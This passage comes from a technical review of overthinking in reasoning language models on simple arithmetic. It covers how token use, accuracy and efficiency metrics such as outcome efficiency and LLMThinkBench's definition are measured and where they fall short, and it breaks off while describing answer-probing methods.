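# Verbosity and overthinking on simple arithmetic: accuracy and token use in reasoning models

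## What overthinking on simple arithmetic means

In research on large language models, overthinking means spending more text on a problem than a correct answer needs. The standard example is the question "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked a range of models this question in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. Models built to reason at length used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones to reach the same answer, or about twenty times as many. One response reached the answer thirteen times. The 1,953% figure dates from December 2024 and applies to the first generation of such models, OpenAI's o1 and its imitators.

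A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a short word, part of a longer one, or a few digits. The model generates one token at a time, and each requires another pass through the network, so an answer with twenty times as many tokens takes roughly twenty times as long to generate. It also costs more, because providers charge by the token. Models split numbers differently. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) classifies Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having tokens for multi-digit numbers, and Qwen 2.5 as splitting every number into single digits. In the Llama model that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined, every whole number up to 999 is a single token. The number 567 can therefore be one token in one model's output and three in another's.

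Long outputs began as a remedy. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that language models solve more multi-step problems when the prompt leads them to write out the intermediate steps, a technique that goes by the name of chain-of-thought prompting. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, explain the benefit in terms of prediction. A model that has to answer a hard problem straight away spreads its probability over many candidate answers, and each written step narrows the field. In symbols, the probability of answer y to question x becomes a sum over possible workings z:

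p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Switching on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen-4B, a small open model, reportedly raised accuracy by 24.1% but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

Developers then trained models to write out their reasoning without being prompted. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek used this method for its R1 model. In the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) credit the method with bringing out extended chains of reasoning and self-correction. Developers now usually fine-tune the model on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. The resulting model is called a reasoning model, and the working it writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace.

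Most leading models now reason in this way, and users can choose roughly how much through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's values run from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and lower effort favours speed and fewer tokens. Anthropic and Google have similar controls, according to a market survey in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. OpenAI bills the reasoning as output. Several of Anthropic's Claude models return only a summary of the trace, but Anthropic charges for the full original, according to its *extended thinking* documentation.

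Some current models use very few tokens on easy questions. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude may answer a simple factual question with no reasoning trace, and at low effort Anthropic expects it to skip the trace on simple tasks generally. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 115 tokens for one-digit addition on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but an average of 2,702 across all eight open reasoning models tested and sums of one to ten digits. Newer models also differ in how much they adjust their reasoning to difficulty, at least on visual puzzles. In *TuringSpace* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max used at most 1.07 times as many.

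### Longer, useless or harmful

Complaints about overthinking often combine three claims: that the output is longer than the problem needs, that the extra length doesn't improve accuracy, and that the extra length causes errors. Each claim needs its own evidence, since showing that a model writes too much for a simple sum doesn't show that the extra text causes mistakes.

A token count on the same problems under comparable settings is enough to show that output is longer. The 1,953% figure is this kind of evidence, and on that one question both groups of models also gave the same answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) observes that earlier work mostly equated overthinking with response length, which does not show what the model used the tokens for. A long trace may be mere repetition, or it may contain a check that corrects one answer in fifty, and a token count cannot distinguish the two.

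To show that the extra length adds no accuracy, a researcher needs to know what the same model would have answered had it stopped sooner. The usual method is to cut a finished trace at successive points and force an answer at each. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does this at every step boundary, finds the earliest cut at which the share of correct answers reaches its maximum, and counts everything after that cut as surplus. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) used a related analysis of five reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had already settled on its final answer.

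Such percentages are easy to over-read because they are calculated in hindsight. An experimenter with the answer key can see that a check was unnecessary on one problem, but the model has no key, and the habit of checking may prevent an error on the next problem. The extra tokens can be safely removed only if accuracy over a whole set of problems holds up when the model stops early, by a rule that does not use the correct answers.

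The claim that extra length causes errors is the hardest to establish. Hu and colleagues report that wrong answers tend to come with longer traces than right ones, but this is weak evidence because difficult problems both lengthen traces and produce mistakes. Better evidence comes from traces that reach the right answer and then end with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking in *Thinking Past the Answer*, and use "verbose overthinking" for traces that continue past a correct answer but still end with it.

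Counting the correct answers lost to longer reasoning is not enough to show that it is a bad policy, because longer reasoning also corrects wrong answers. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compares the two effects in a 32-billion-parameter model of the DeepSeek-R1 family on graduate-level science questions. Changes from right to wrong were 0.28 times as frequent as changes from wrong to right at a budget of 2,000 tokens, and 2.84 times as frequent at 16,000. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to a peak of 55.6% at 10,000 tokens, then fell to 53.1%, a loss of 2.5 points after a gain of 14.2. But a model could be expected to need some working on these questions, so the result does not establish whether simple arithmetic shows the same pattern.

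### A definition that compares models

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, built LLMThinkBench, a benchmark of 14 basic mathematical tasks on which they tested 53 language models. Their formal definition of overthinking does not look inside a trace at all. A model M overthinks a task if there exists some more concise model M′ that is at least as accurate on it. In symbols, two conditions must hold together:

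E[ 1{P(M′(x)) = f(x)} ] ≥ E[ 1{P(M(x)) = f(x)} ]

E[ |M′(x)| ] < E[ |M(x)| ]

Here x is a problem drawn at random from the task, f(x) is its correct answer, P is the program that extracts a final answer from the model's output, and |M(x)| is the length of that output. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the extracted answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so its average, E, is the model's accuracy. The upper line compares accuracy, and the lower line compares length.

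Under this definition, whether a model overthinks depends on which other models it is compared with. An unchanged model can start to count as overthinking when a new model matches its accuracy with fewer tokens. A model that no other matches in accuracy never counts as overthinking, however much it writes. The definition also sets no minimum margin. Averaged over the 14 tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 89.88% with 338.8 tokens per answer, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.23% with 328.8. By these averages, GPT-4.1 overthinks by ten tokens, although neither is a reasoning model and the gap in accuracy is much smaller than the spread of two points or more that Srivastava and colleagues report for each score.

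A more serious limitation is that the comparison doesn't show which tokens, if any, were wasted. M's responses may be longer because M repeats itself, or because M′ is a stronger model that can do in one step what M has to write out. In the second case, M could need every token it produces and would lose accuracy if some were cut. Chen and colleagues use "overthinking" to describe the tokens within a single response that go to redundant solutions. The two usages will often pick out the same models, but the existence of a shorter and equally accurate competitor does not by itself show that a trace contains anything superfluous.

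### What counts as simple

Researchers use the word "simple" for different kinds of arithmetic problems. The easiest are one-digit sums such as 2 + 3, all of which a model may well have memorised. Operations on long lists are harder. LLMThinkBench includes tasks such as finding the sum, median, sorted order or number of odd entries for lists of 8, 16, 32 or 64 integers between −1,000 and 1,000. Each step is easy, but adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions in a row, and a single mistake makes the total wrong.

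Products grow much faster than sums, so even a basic multiplication problem can have a very long answer. Srivastava and colleagues limit multiplication to two, four or eight numbers to avoid overflow, but the product of eight numbers drawn evenly from that range typically has about 21 digits, more than a pocket calculator can display.

In grade-school word problems, the solver has to work out which calculation to do. Two common collections are ASDIV, from elementary-school material, and GSM8K, whose problems a middle-school student should be able to solve. *CODA* (2026) gives an easy example from a third collection, SVAMP. Danny picks up 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps in a park, and his collection now holds 31 caps and 9 wrappers. The question is how many more wrappers than caps he found in the park. Two of the four numbers are irrelevant, so the solver only has to compute 65 − 5.

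Some language models do worse on bare arithmetic than on word problems, which people usually find harder. Srivastava and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models that scored over 95% on the word problems in GSM8K scored below 75% on LLMThinkBench's bare arithmetic. They suspect that the models rely on memorised shortcuts. The size of the calculations may also matter, since a GSM8K problem usually needs a handful of small operations and a 64-number list needs dozens.

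A calculator applies the same exact procedure to any digits, carrying from right to left. A language model that answers directly has a fixed amount of computation for each token, and it writes the leading digits first, even though they depend on carries from columns further right. In 234 + 567, an example that Srivastava and colleagues use, the hundreds column alone gives 7, but the correct first digit is 8 because the units carry into the tens and the tens into the hundreds. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 801 in a single prediction, and a model that writes digit by digit has to get the 8 right before it writes the other digits.

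Writing out the steps eases the constraint because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models don't effectively use more layers per token than the base models they were built from, and that their improvement comes from longer contexts. The running totals in the trace of a long sum can therefore be part of the calculation.

Caldarella and colleagues define a problem's difficulty relative to a model, as the smallest amount of its own reasoning the model needs before it gives the right answer. By that measure, 2 + 3 has a difficulty of zero for any model that can answer it without reasoning. A list of 64 integers may be trivial for one model but require several hundred tokens of reasoning from another model.

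## Setting the problems, counting the tokens and marking the answers

In *LLMThinkBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a program generates new problems instead of drawing on a fixed collection. A template turns each problem into a prompt, the model responds, and a parser extracts the final answer. Choices at each of these four stages affect the measured accuracy, the token counts or both.

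The generator starts from a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so anyone who uses the same seed gets the same problems. It draws each number from −1,000 to 1,000 with equal probability. Apart from multiplication and the list tasks, four tasks take a pair of numbers: subtraction, absolute difference, division and comparison. For division, the generator redraws any zero divisor. For comparison, it makes about a third of the pairs equal; otherwise, equal pairs would occur on average once in 2,001 draws.

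Each open model answered 1,000 problems per task in each of three rounds, called folds, for a total of 42,000 problems across the 14 tasks. Closed models answered only 100 per task because of the cost. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 100 problems give a margin of error of about six percentage points on a single task. Averaging over 14 tasks cuts the margin to less than two points, so closed models' overall scores are much more precise than their scores on any one task.

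Each prompt asks for the final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it. Srivastava and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to a low 0.1 and let models write up to their maximum length. *LLMThinkBench*, the software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives different defaults, with a temperature of 0.7, numbers from −100 to 100, lists of eight numbers and a cap of 512 tokens. That cap would cut off most long reasoning traces, so a run with the defaults would not reproduce the published results.

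Fresh problems are meant to keep models from repeating answers from their training data. This works for lists of eight numbers, since about 2.6 × 10²⁶ are possible. But only 4,004,001 pairs are possible, and the training data may well contain the answers to many of them.

### How simple the problems are

The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Comparing two numbers takes no calculation. Multiplying eight numbers by the school method typically takes about 200 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions, so a model that uses several hundred tokens to do it isn't necessarily overthinking.

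The mode task has a different problem. The mode is the value that appears most often in a list, but a random list of eight numbers from this range almost never contains a repeat. The probability that n numbers are all different is

P(n) = (1 − 1/2001) × (1 − 2/2001) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/2001)

The expected share of lists with no repeated number is 98.6% for 8 numbers, 94.2% for 16, 77.9% for 32 and 36.1% for 64. If the four lengths are equally common, the share across all lists is about 77%.

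Srivastava and colleagues define the mode of a list without repeats as the entire list, and the prompt tells the model to return every value that ties for the highest frequency. In the usual "mode" problem, the model therefore only has to check that no number repeats and copy out the whole list. Many textbooks teach that such a list has no mode, and a model that gave that answer would presumably be marked wrong.

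The marking rule doesn't match the prompt either. Under the rule, a valid answer is an element with the highest frequency, so every element of a list without repeats qualifies. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a wider benchmark from the same group, accepts any one of the tied values as correct. If LLMThinkBench does the same, a model can get credit by naming any number in the list, while a model that copies out all 64 as instructed uses many more tokens for the same credit.

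Averaged over all models, the statistical tasks (mean, median and mode) had the lowest accuracy, 64.7%, and the longest responses, 623 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that models struggle with multi-step procedures even when each step is elementary. That may be true of the mean and the median, but confusion over the mode could explain some of the errors and length.

### Finding the answer in the response

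The parser tries four methods in order. It looks for the last boxed expression, then for text after a phrase such as "final answer", then for the last value returned or printed in a block of code. If all three fail, it takes the first plausible number from the closing lines. If a candidate answer fails a test specific to the task, the parser goes on to the next method.

Srivastava and colleagues checked 500 responses by hand and report that the parser succeeded on 98.7% of them. Their breakdown by method does not support that figure:

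| Method | Share of responses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed expression | 68.4% | 94.2% |
| Answer phrase | 22.3% | 88.7% |
| Code block | 5.1% | 85.3% |
| Closing lines | 4.2% | 72.1% |

The methods' shares add up to 100%, and their average success rate, weighted by share, is 91.6%. Later methods might have succeeded where earlier ones failed, but the table does not show this. The 98.7% figure would mean 493.5 of the 500 responses, which is not a whole number, and the same percentage appears elsewhere in the paper as the extraction rate over 2.1 million responses. The parser's real failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, and the upper end is larger than many of the differences between models.

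Parsing failures are probably more common in some models than in others. Srivastava and colleagues report that 47% of the failures were responses with several contradictory answers, 31% had an answer buried in thousands of tokens, and 22% were malfunctions such as endless repetition of one character. All three are more likely in long outputs. They write that they exclude unparseable responses when calculating accuracy, which would favour models that write at length. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 problems right and 100 of its responses are unparseable, its accuracy is 70% with those responses included and 77.8% without them.

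There are good reasons to doubt that they actually excluded unparseable responses. Their accuracy formula divides by the total number of problems, and the sample task in the PyPI documentation scores an unparseable response as zero. In sorting, the parser accepts a list only if it contains the original numbers in ascending order, so every wrong answer would count as unparseable. Excluding those answers would give every model 100% on sorting.

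The experiments with short outputs also suggest that Srivastava and colleagues marked responses without an answer as wrong. When they cut Qwen3-14B off at 1,024 tokens, the share of responses in the required format fell from 99.27% to 49.89%, and accuracy fell from 86.52% to 35.18%. Accuracy would probably have fallen much less if they had excluded responses without an answer. The last of the four methods may also have lowered accuracy by taking a running total from an unfinished trace as the final answer.

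If unparseable responses count as errors, the marking penalises models that fail to finish. It can also favour long outputs in sorting and division, where the check for a valid candidate answer already compares it with the correct result. A response with a wrong boxed answer could therefore still earn credit if the right answer follows an answer phrase elsewhere, and a longer response has more places where that can happen.

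Missing answers may also explain why Gemini-2.5-Flash scored so differently in two experiments. In the main results, its accuracy was 55.18%, with 63.49% of responses in the required format and an average of 186 tokens. In a separate experiment on reasoning effort, it scored 92% with reasoning disabled, with 95% of responses in the required format and 389 tokens. Many empty or truncated responses in the main run would account for all three differences. Whatever the cause, the 37-point gap is too large for the lower score to be a reliable measure of the model's arithmetic.

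### What a token count measures

For open models, Srivastava and colleagues count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For closed models, they name a tokenizer published by OpenAI in their appendix but refer to counts from the providers' interfaces in the main text. When no tokenizer is known, they count the words and multiply by 1.33.

That multiplier is too low for arithmetic. GPT-4.1's responses averaged 152.2 words, which it converts to about 202 tokens, but the reported average is 338.8. Digits and symbols take more tokens per word than ordinary prose does.

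Differences between tokenizers matter most when a response repeats many numbers. The digits in a list of 64 numbers take about 64 tokens in a Llama 3 model and about 185 in Qwen 2.5, so Qwen would appear more verbose even if it wrote the same text.

The published averages show no sign of this effect. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both average about 2.6 characters per token. Qwen's responses may have contained more prose, or the same tokenizer may have counted both models. A shared tokenizer would make the comparison of text length fairer, but Qwen's count would then not be the number of tokens it generated.

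LLMThinkBench also reports word and character counts. Character counts are the best of the three for comparing how much different models write, because token counts depend on the tokenizer and word counts depend on spacing. For example, "45 + 78 = 123" is five words, and "45+78=123" is one. Character counts are only a rough guide to cost, however.

These figures are all averages, which a few very long responses can distort. If 1% of a model's responses ran to 32,000 tokens, they would add about 320 to its average, nearly the length of a typical GPT-4.1 response. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of instruction following, where Grok 4.20 produced 870,000 output tokens with reasoning switched off and 48,000 with it on. The paper attributes this to a probable malfunction and excludes the pair from its totals. A median would show the length of a typical response,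 though the mean is the right figure for calculating a total bill.

### Two very different counts for GPT-5

The largest uncertainty in LLMThinkBench's token counts comes from hidden reasoning tokens, which providers bill for but don't show in full. Srivastava and colleagues report two sets of counts for several closed models, one from the main results and the experiments on reasoning effort, and the other from the baseline for an experiment in which models could use tools such as a calculator. Both columns below are for models working without tools.

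| Model | Tokens in main or effort results | Tokens in tool experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low to high effort) | 19–24 | 992 |
| GPT-5-mini (low to high) | 23–37 | 799 |
| GPT-5-nano (low to high) | 15–16 | 1,377 |
| o3 (low to high) | 52–56 | 857 |
| o3-mini (low to high) | 340–368 | 1,101 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (all budgets) | 245–312 | 268 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 329 | 916 |
| GPT-4.1 | 339 | 409 |
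| Phi-4 | 379 | 379 |

For GPT-5 and o3, the smaller counts most likely cover only the visible answer, while the larger ones include the hidden reasoning. The character counts support this inference. At medium effort, GPT-5's responses averaged 20.5 tokens and 46.8 characters, or 2.3 characters per token. GPT-4.1, which has no hidden reasoning, averaged 2.2. If GPT-5's token count had included hidden reasoning, its ratio would have been far lower, because hidden tokens add no characters to the response.

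The effect of the effort setting supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 averaged 158 tokens at minimal effort and only 19 at low effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 96%. The drop in tokens would make sense if the working moved from the visible response into the hidden trace. It is hard to explain otherwise, since the model was told to reason more.

But hidden tokens can't explain the whole table, because GPT-4.1-mini is not a reasoning model and its count still rises from 329 to 916. The two experiments may have used different problems. Srivastava and colleagues ran the tool experiment on the "easy suite", a name they also use for a set of 29 tasks in BeyondBench. But Phi-4 has the same accuracy and rounded token count in both sets of results, so at least some of the figures for open models seem to come from the original 14 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro's count of 268 is no higher than in the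 effort experiment, which suggests that its hidden reasoning is missing from both columns.

The public software does not settle the question. Its documentation on PyPI covers only models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, and the latest version listed there (PyPI, 2025) dates from 17 June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5.

The choice of count greatly affects comparisons between open and closed models. Phi-4-reasoning, an open model whose whole trace is visible, averaged 6,066 tokens. That is about 300 times GPT-5's count at medium effort, but only six times the count of 992. The smaller ratio is much closer to other findings. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. Any efficiency score based on visible tokens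 alone will greatly favour models that hide their reasoning.

The small differences in token counts between GPT-5's effort settings therefore don't show how much it reasoned. The increase from 20.5 to 24.2 tokens between medium and high effort is in the visible answer only, and the hidden trace could have doubled in length without changing either number.

Other studies count tokens differently. Zeng and colleagues include billable reasoning tokens. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) reports reasoning length where the provider exposes it and output length elsewhere, applying the same rule to every method. These counts are adequate for comparing two methods on one model, but not for comparing models with visible reasoning to models with hidden reasoning.

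### Variation between runs

A reasoning model can use very different numbers of tokens when it receives the same question twice. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites earlier research in which repeated runs of the same query varied substantially in cost, and the number of thinking tokens differed by up to 9.7 times. The queries included competition mathematics and programming, so token use may vary less on simple sums.

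*The Price of Thinking* tested Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, with five calls per problem at each setting. It treats the repeated calls as evidence about how the model behaves on one problem, not as additional problems. LLMThinkBench is less clear about whether its repeated runs, called folds, use new problems. Srivastava and colleagues describe a new seed, and therefore new problems, for each fold, but the sample task in the package documentation generates one set and uses it for every fold. If each fold has new problems, the spread in scores between folds reflects both which problems were drawn and the model's inconsistency. If every fold uses the same set, the spread reflects only the inconsistency and will usually understate how much the score would change with new problems.

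Most of this variation averages out over thousands of problems, but it has more effect on comparisons of individual responses. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate overthinking with a division problem on which Phi-4 used 47 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456, or 31 times as many. They give the same two counts for 984 ÷ 24 in one place and for 846 ÷ 18 in another, so the counts must be wrong for at least one of these problems. The averages of 379 and 6,066 tokens, a ratio of 16, are much better evidence of the difference between the two models.

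## Measuring tokens spent beyond a correct answer

Measuring how much of a model's output was unnecessary depends on an estimate of how many tokens the problem required. Published measures use different baselines: the first correct answer in the response, the shortest known correct response, a fixed allowance, or the earliest point at which the model could have answered if interrupted. These can give very different results for the same response. If a 300-token response states the right answer only at the end, it contains no waste when the baseline is the first correct answer, but 240 wasted tokens when the baseline is another model's 60-token correct response.

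### The first correct answer

Chen and colleagues divide each response into solutions, meaning stretches of text that each state an answer. They used a conventional model, Llama-3.3-70B, to find the divisions. Their main measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of a response's tokens that the model had used when it first stated the correct answer, averaged over N problems:

ξ_O = (1/N) Σ_i σ_i · (T̂_i / T_i)

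T_i is the total number of tokens in response i, and T̂_i is the number up to the first correct answer. The term σ_i is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise, so a response that never reaches the correct answer scores zero.

In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, answered 2 + 3 with 901 tokens containing 13 solutions. The first solution gave the correct answer, 5, in 39 tokens, so the response's outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

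Someone might defend the other 12 solutions on the grounds that solving a problem in several ways deepens understanding. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a second measure, process efficiency, which gives credit for each new strategy whether or not it leads to the right answer:

ξ_P = (1/N) Σ_i (D_i / T_i)

D_i is the number of tokens in solutions whose strategy had not appeared earlier in the response. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, such as recalling the fact, counting objects, checking by subtraction, and converting the numbers to binary or Roman numerals. The first solution using each strategy took 39, 109, 39, 29, 29, 19 and 59 tokens, for a total of 323 and a process efficiency of 35.8%.

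The same pattern appeared in milder form on ordinary problems. Chen and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on elementary word problems (ASDIV), grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and 500 high-school competition problems (MATH500). When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct over 92% of the time, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response.

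They conclude that later solutions add little accuracy, but the 92% figure allows for a larger effect. In up to 8% of these responses, the first solution was wrong and a later one was right. Losing all those answers would be serious on a test where the model scores 97%. The loss on elementary problems is probably much smaller, since 92% is a minimum across all three test sets, including the competition problems.

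The ASDIV results, from models released in 2024 and January 2025, were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Solutions | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.6% | 166 | 1.0 | 95.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 96.3% | 213 | 1.0 | 96.3% | 100% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 742 | 3.5 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 845 | 4.5 | 45.9% | 64.3% |

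DeepSeek-R1 used 679 more tokens per problem than Llama and got 1.5 more problems right in every hundred. That is about 45,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Even this small gain may not come from the longer reasoning, because the two models also differ in size and training.

Models overthink easy problems most if overthinking is measured by repeated solutions, but not if it is measured by tokens. On MATH500, where difficulty runs from level 1 to level 5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions per problem on levels 1 and 2 and 3.9 on levels 4 and 5, while QwQ averaged 3.7 and 3.0. Total length still rose with difficulty because each solution to a hard problem is much longer. Repetition does not always fall with difficulty across test sets. QwQ averaged 3.1 solutions per problem on GSM8K and 3.2 on the harder MATH500.

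Outcome efficiency is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on both accuracy and the tokens spent after the first correct answer. For a model that gives only one solution per problem, it equals accuracy. On MATH500, Llama-3.3-70B had an outcome efficiency of 75.4%, equal to its accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1 had 51.0% despite solving 96.4% of the problems. Dividing outcome efficiency by accuracy roughly separates the two effects. For DeepSeek-R1 on ASDIV, outcome efficiency was 45.9% and accuracy was 97.1%. The ratio is about 47%, so on average slightly more than half of the tokens in a correct response came after the first correct answer.

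Outcome efficiency also treats every token before the first correct answer as necessary. A response that took 2,000 tokens to reach the correct answer and then stopped would score 100%. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solutions averaged 287 tokens, while Llama's entire responses averaged 166. Different tokenizers may explain part of that gap, but outcome efficiency counts none of it as waste.

A response can earn credit even if its final answer is wrong, because σ_i requires only that at least one solution in the response be correct. If a 100-token response reaches the correct answer at token 90 but ends with a wrong one, it still scores 90%.

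### The shortest correct response

Comparing several responses to the same problem can show when a response's first solution is itself too long. Chen and colleagues sampled ten QwQ responses to each problem in a training set and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest correct responses averaged 1,051 tokens, less than half the average of 2,259 for the longest.

Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, turn this kind of comparison into two scores. They collect responses from a group of models and take the shortest correct one as the minimum for each question. A model's global overthinking score is its average excess over that minimum:

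O_g(M) = (1/|D|) Σ_q ( E[Sp(M, q)] − min_M′ Sp(M′, q) )

Sp is the number of tokens in a response, E is the average over the model's responses to question q, and M′ ranges over all the models in the group. The local envelope score uses one model at a time and takes the difference between its longest and shortest responses:

O_env(M) = (1/|D|) Σ_q ( max Sp(M, q) − min Sp(M, q) )

Suppose a model answers a question correctly three times, with 100, 300 and 500 tokens, and the best response from any other model takes 60. For that question, its global score is 300 − 60 = 240 tokens and its local score is 500 − 100 = 400 tokens.

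The local score measures inconsistency more than waste. A model that used exactly 5,000 tokens every time it added 2 and 3 would have a local score of zero. The score also tends to grow with the number of responses per question, since a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually long or short response.

The global score counts uniformly long responses as excessive, but it changes when researchers add or remove models from the group. LLMThinkBench's definition of overthinking has the same weakness. A lucky guess can also set the minimum, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where a short response with no valid reasoning may still be correct. This matters less for arithmetic, where a model is unlikely to guess a four-digit total correctly.

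The five reasoning models had published global scores between 3,698 and 11,248 tokens, while the eight conventional models had scores between 90 and 1,755. But these scores come from MATH500, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that such tests contain very few easy questions that still draw long responses.

DUMB500 is a set of 500 questions that people can answer without effort, divided into mathematics, conversation, programming and everyday writing tasks. The mathematics questions cover the four basic operations, comparing numbers, fractions and percentages, squares and square roots, unit conversion, number sequences, simple geometry and elementary logic.

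On the mathematics questions, models that used more tokens were no more accurate. In the other three areas, they tended to score lower. Both results come from comparing different models, so they do not show how writing less would affect any one model's accuracy.

One result suggests that models often get these questions wrong on some attempts and right on others. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family averaged 3,570 tokens per response and was right 58% of the time, but at least one of ten attempts was correct for 97% of the questions. It is unclear whether these figures describe the mathematics questions or all of DUMB500, because the same token average appears in a table about grading other kinds of answer.

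### A fixed token allowance

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, avoid the need for a reference response by setting a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. A correct answer earns less credit as the model uses more of this allowance. The calculation starts with the share of problems that the model solves in fewer than t thinking tokens:

OAA_t = (1/n) Σ_i c_i · 1{T_i < t}

Here c_i is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and T_i is the number of thinking tokens. The final score averages this share over every threshold from 0 to 1,000:

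AUC_OAA = (1/1000) ∫₀¹⁰⁰⁰ OAA_t dt

For a single correct answer, this comes to 1 − T/1000, or zero if the model used 1,000 tokens or more. Wrong answers score zero. Suppose a model solves three of four problems correctly, using 0, 300 and 1,500 thinking tokens, and gets the fourth wrong after 50. The scores are 1, 0.7, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.425, although the model's accuracy is 75%.

The 1,000-token limit strongly affects the results. A correct answer after 1,500 tokens scores the same as one after 30,000, but with a limit of 4,000, the shorter response would score 0.625. *The Price of a Second Thought* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2025) criticises token-efficiency evaluations for neglecting problem difficulty. A single limit is open to that criticism because 1,000 tokens is generous for 2 + 3 but could be tight for a sum of 64 numbers.

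Only tokens that a model explicitly marks as thinking count towards the limit. GPT-4.1 therefore has a count of zero, although it wrote an average of 339 tokens per answer on LLMThinkBench's arithmetic. A reasoning model could raise its score by moving its working from the trace to the visible answer, without writing any less. The score measures how much a model uses its reasoning trace, so comparisons with conventional models need that caveat.

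The easy half of the benchmark contains 1,327 general questions in 72 subjects and 133 mathematics problems from the two lowest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. One of the general questions is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. Aggarwal and colleagues used Llama-4-Maverick, a conventional model, to write the general questions and kept only those it answered correctly in all eight attempts, which leaves little room for reasoning to improve accuracy on them. They did not apply this filter to the mathematics problems.

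The score penalises long traces heavily. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can run with reasoning on or off, answered 95.9% of the easy questions correctly with reasoning off and scored 95.8 out of 100. With reasoning on, its accuracy rose to 98.1%, but it used 1,588 thinking tokens per question and its score fell to 16.3. Some reasoning models used far fewer tokens. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 154 thinking tokens with 97.1% accuracy, and OpenAI's o3 averaged 235 with 97.5%.

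Aggarwal and colleagues show the separate results for simple mathematics only in a chart of four models, but their tables allow an estimate for two models. The tables give averages for all the easy questions and for the general ones alone. If the overall average gives equal weight to mathematics and general questions, the mathematics results are:

| Model | Accuracy on simple mathematics | Thinking tokens on simple mathematics | Thinking tokens on general questions |
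|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 2,322 | 854 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.9% | 1,782 | 562 |

Equal weighting is almost certainly right, since weighting by the number of questions would put Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics above 100%. By the same calculation, the model's score on simple mathematics was only about 2 out of 100 despite near-perfect accuracy, so most of its correct answers must have taken close to 1,000 thinking tokens or more.

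GPT-OSS-20B also produced longer traces on mathematics, using ten times as many thinking tokens as on the general questions. Numbers alone may lengthen traces. Within the general set, models used substantially more tokens when the answer was a number, even on simple factual questions. For four of the five Qwen3 models tested, reasoning made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on those questions.

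Qwen3 models' reasoning traces also grew by about 42 tokens for each unrelated wrong option that Aggarwal and colleagues added to multiple-choice questions. These results suggest that the length of a model's reasoning depends partly on superficial features of the question.

### Interrupting the trace

A model may be able to give the right answer well before it writes one down. Researchers can check for this by cutting a finished reasoning trace at several points and forcing the model to answer at each one, a method often called answer probing.

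The most detailed study of this kind is *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, from October 2026. It collects 16 traces per problem from each model, places cuts roughly every 256 tokens, and generates 16 answers from each cut. P(k) is the share of those answers that are correct after k steps, L(k) is the number of thinking tokens up to that point, and n is the last step. If k* is the earliest cut at which P reaches its maximum, the two measures are:

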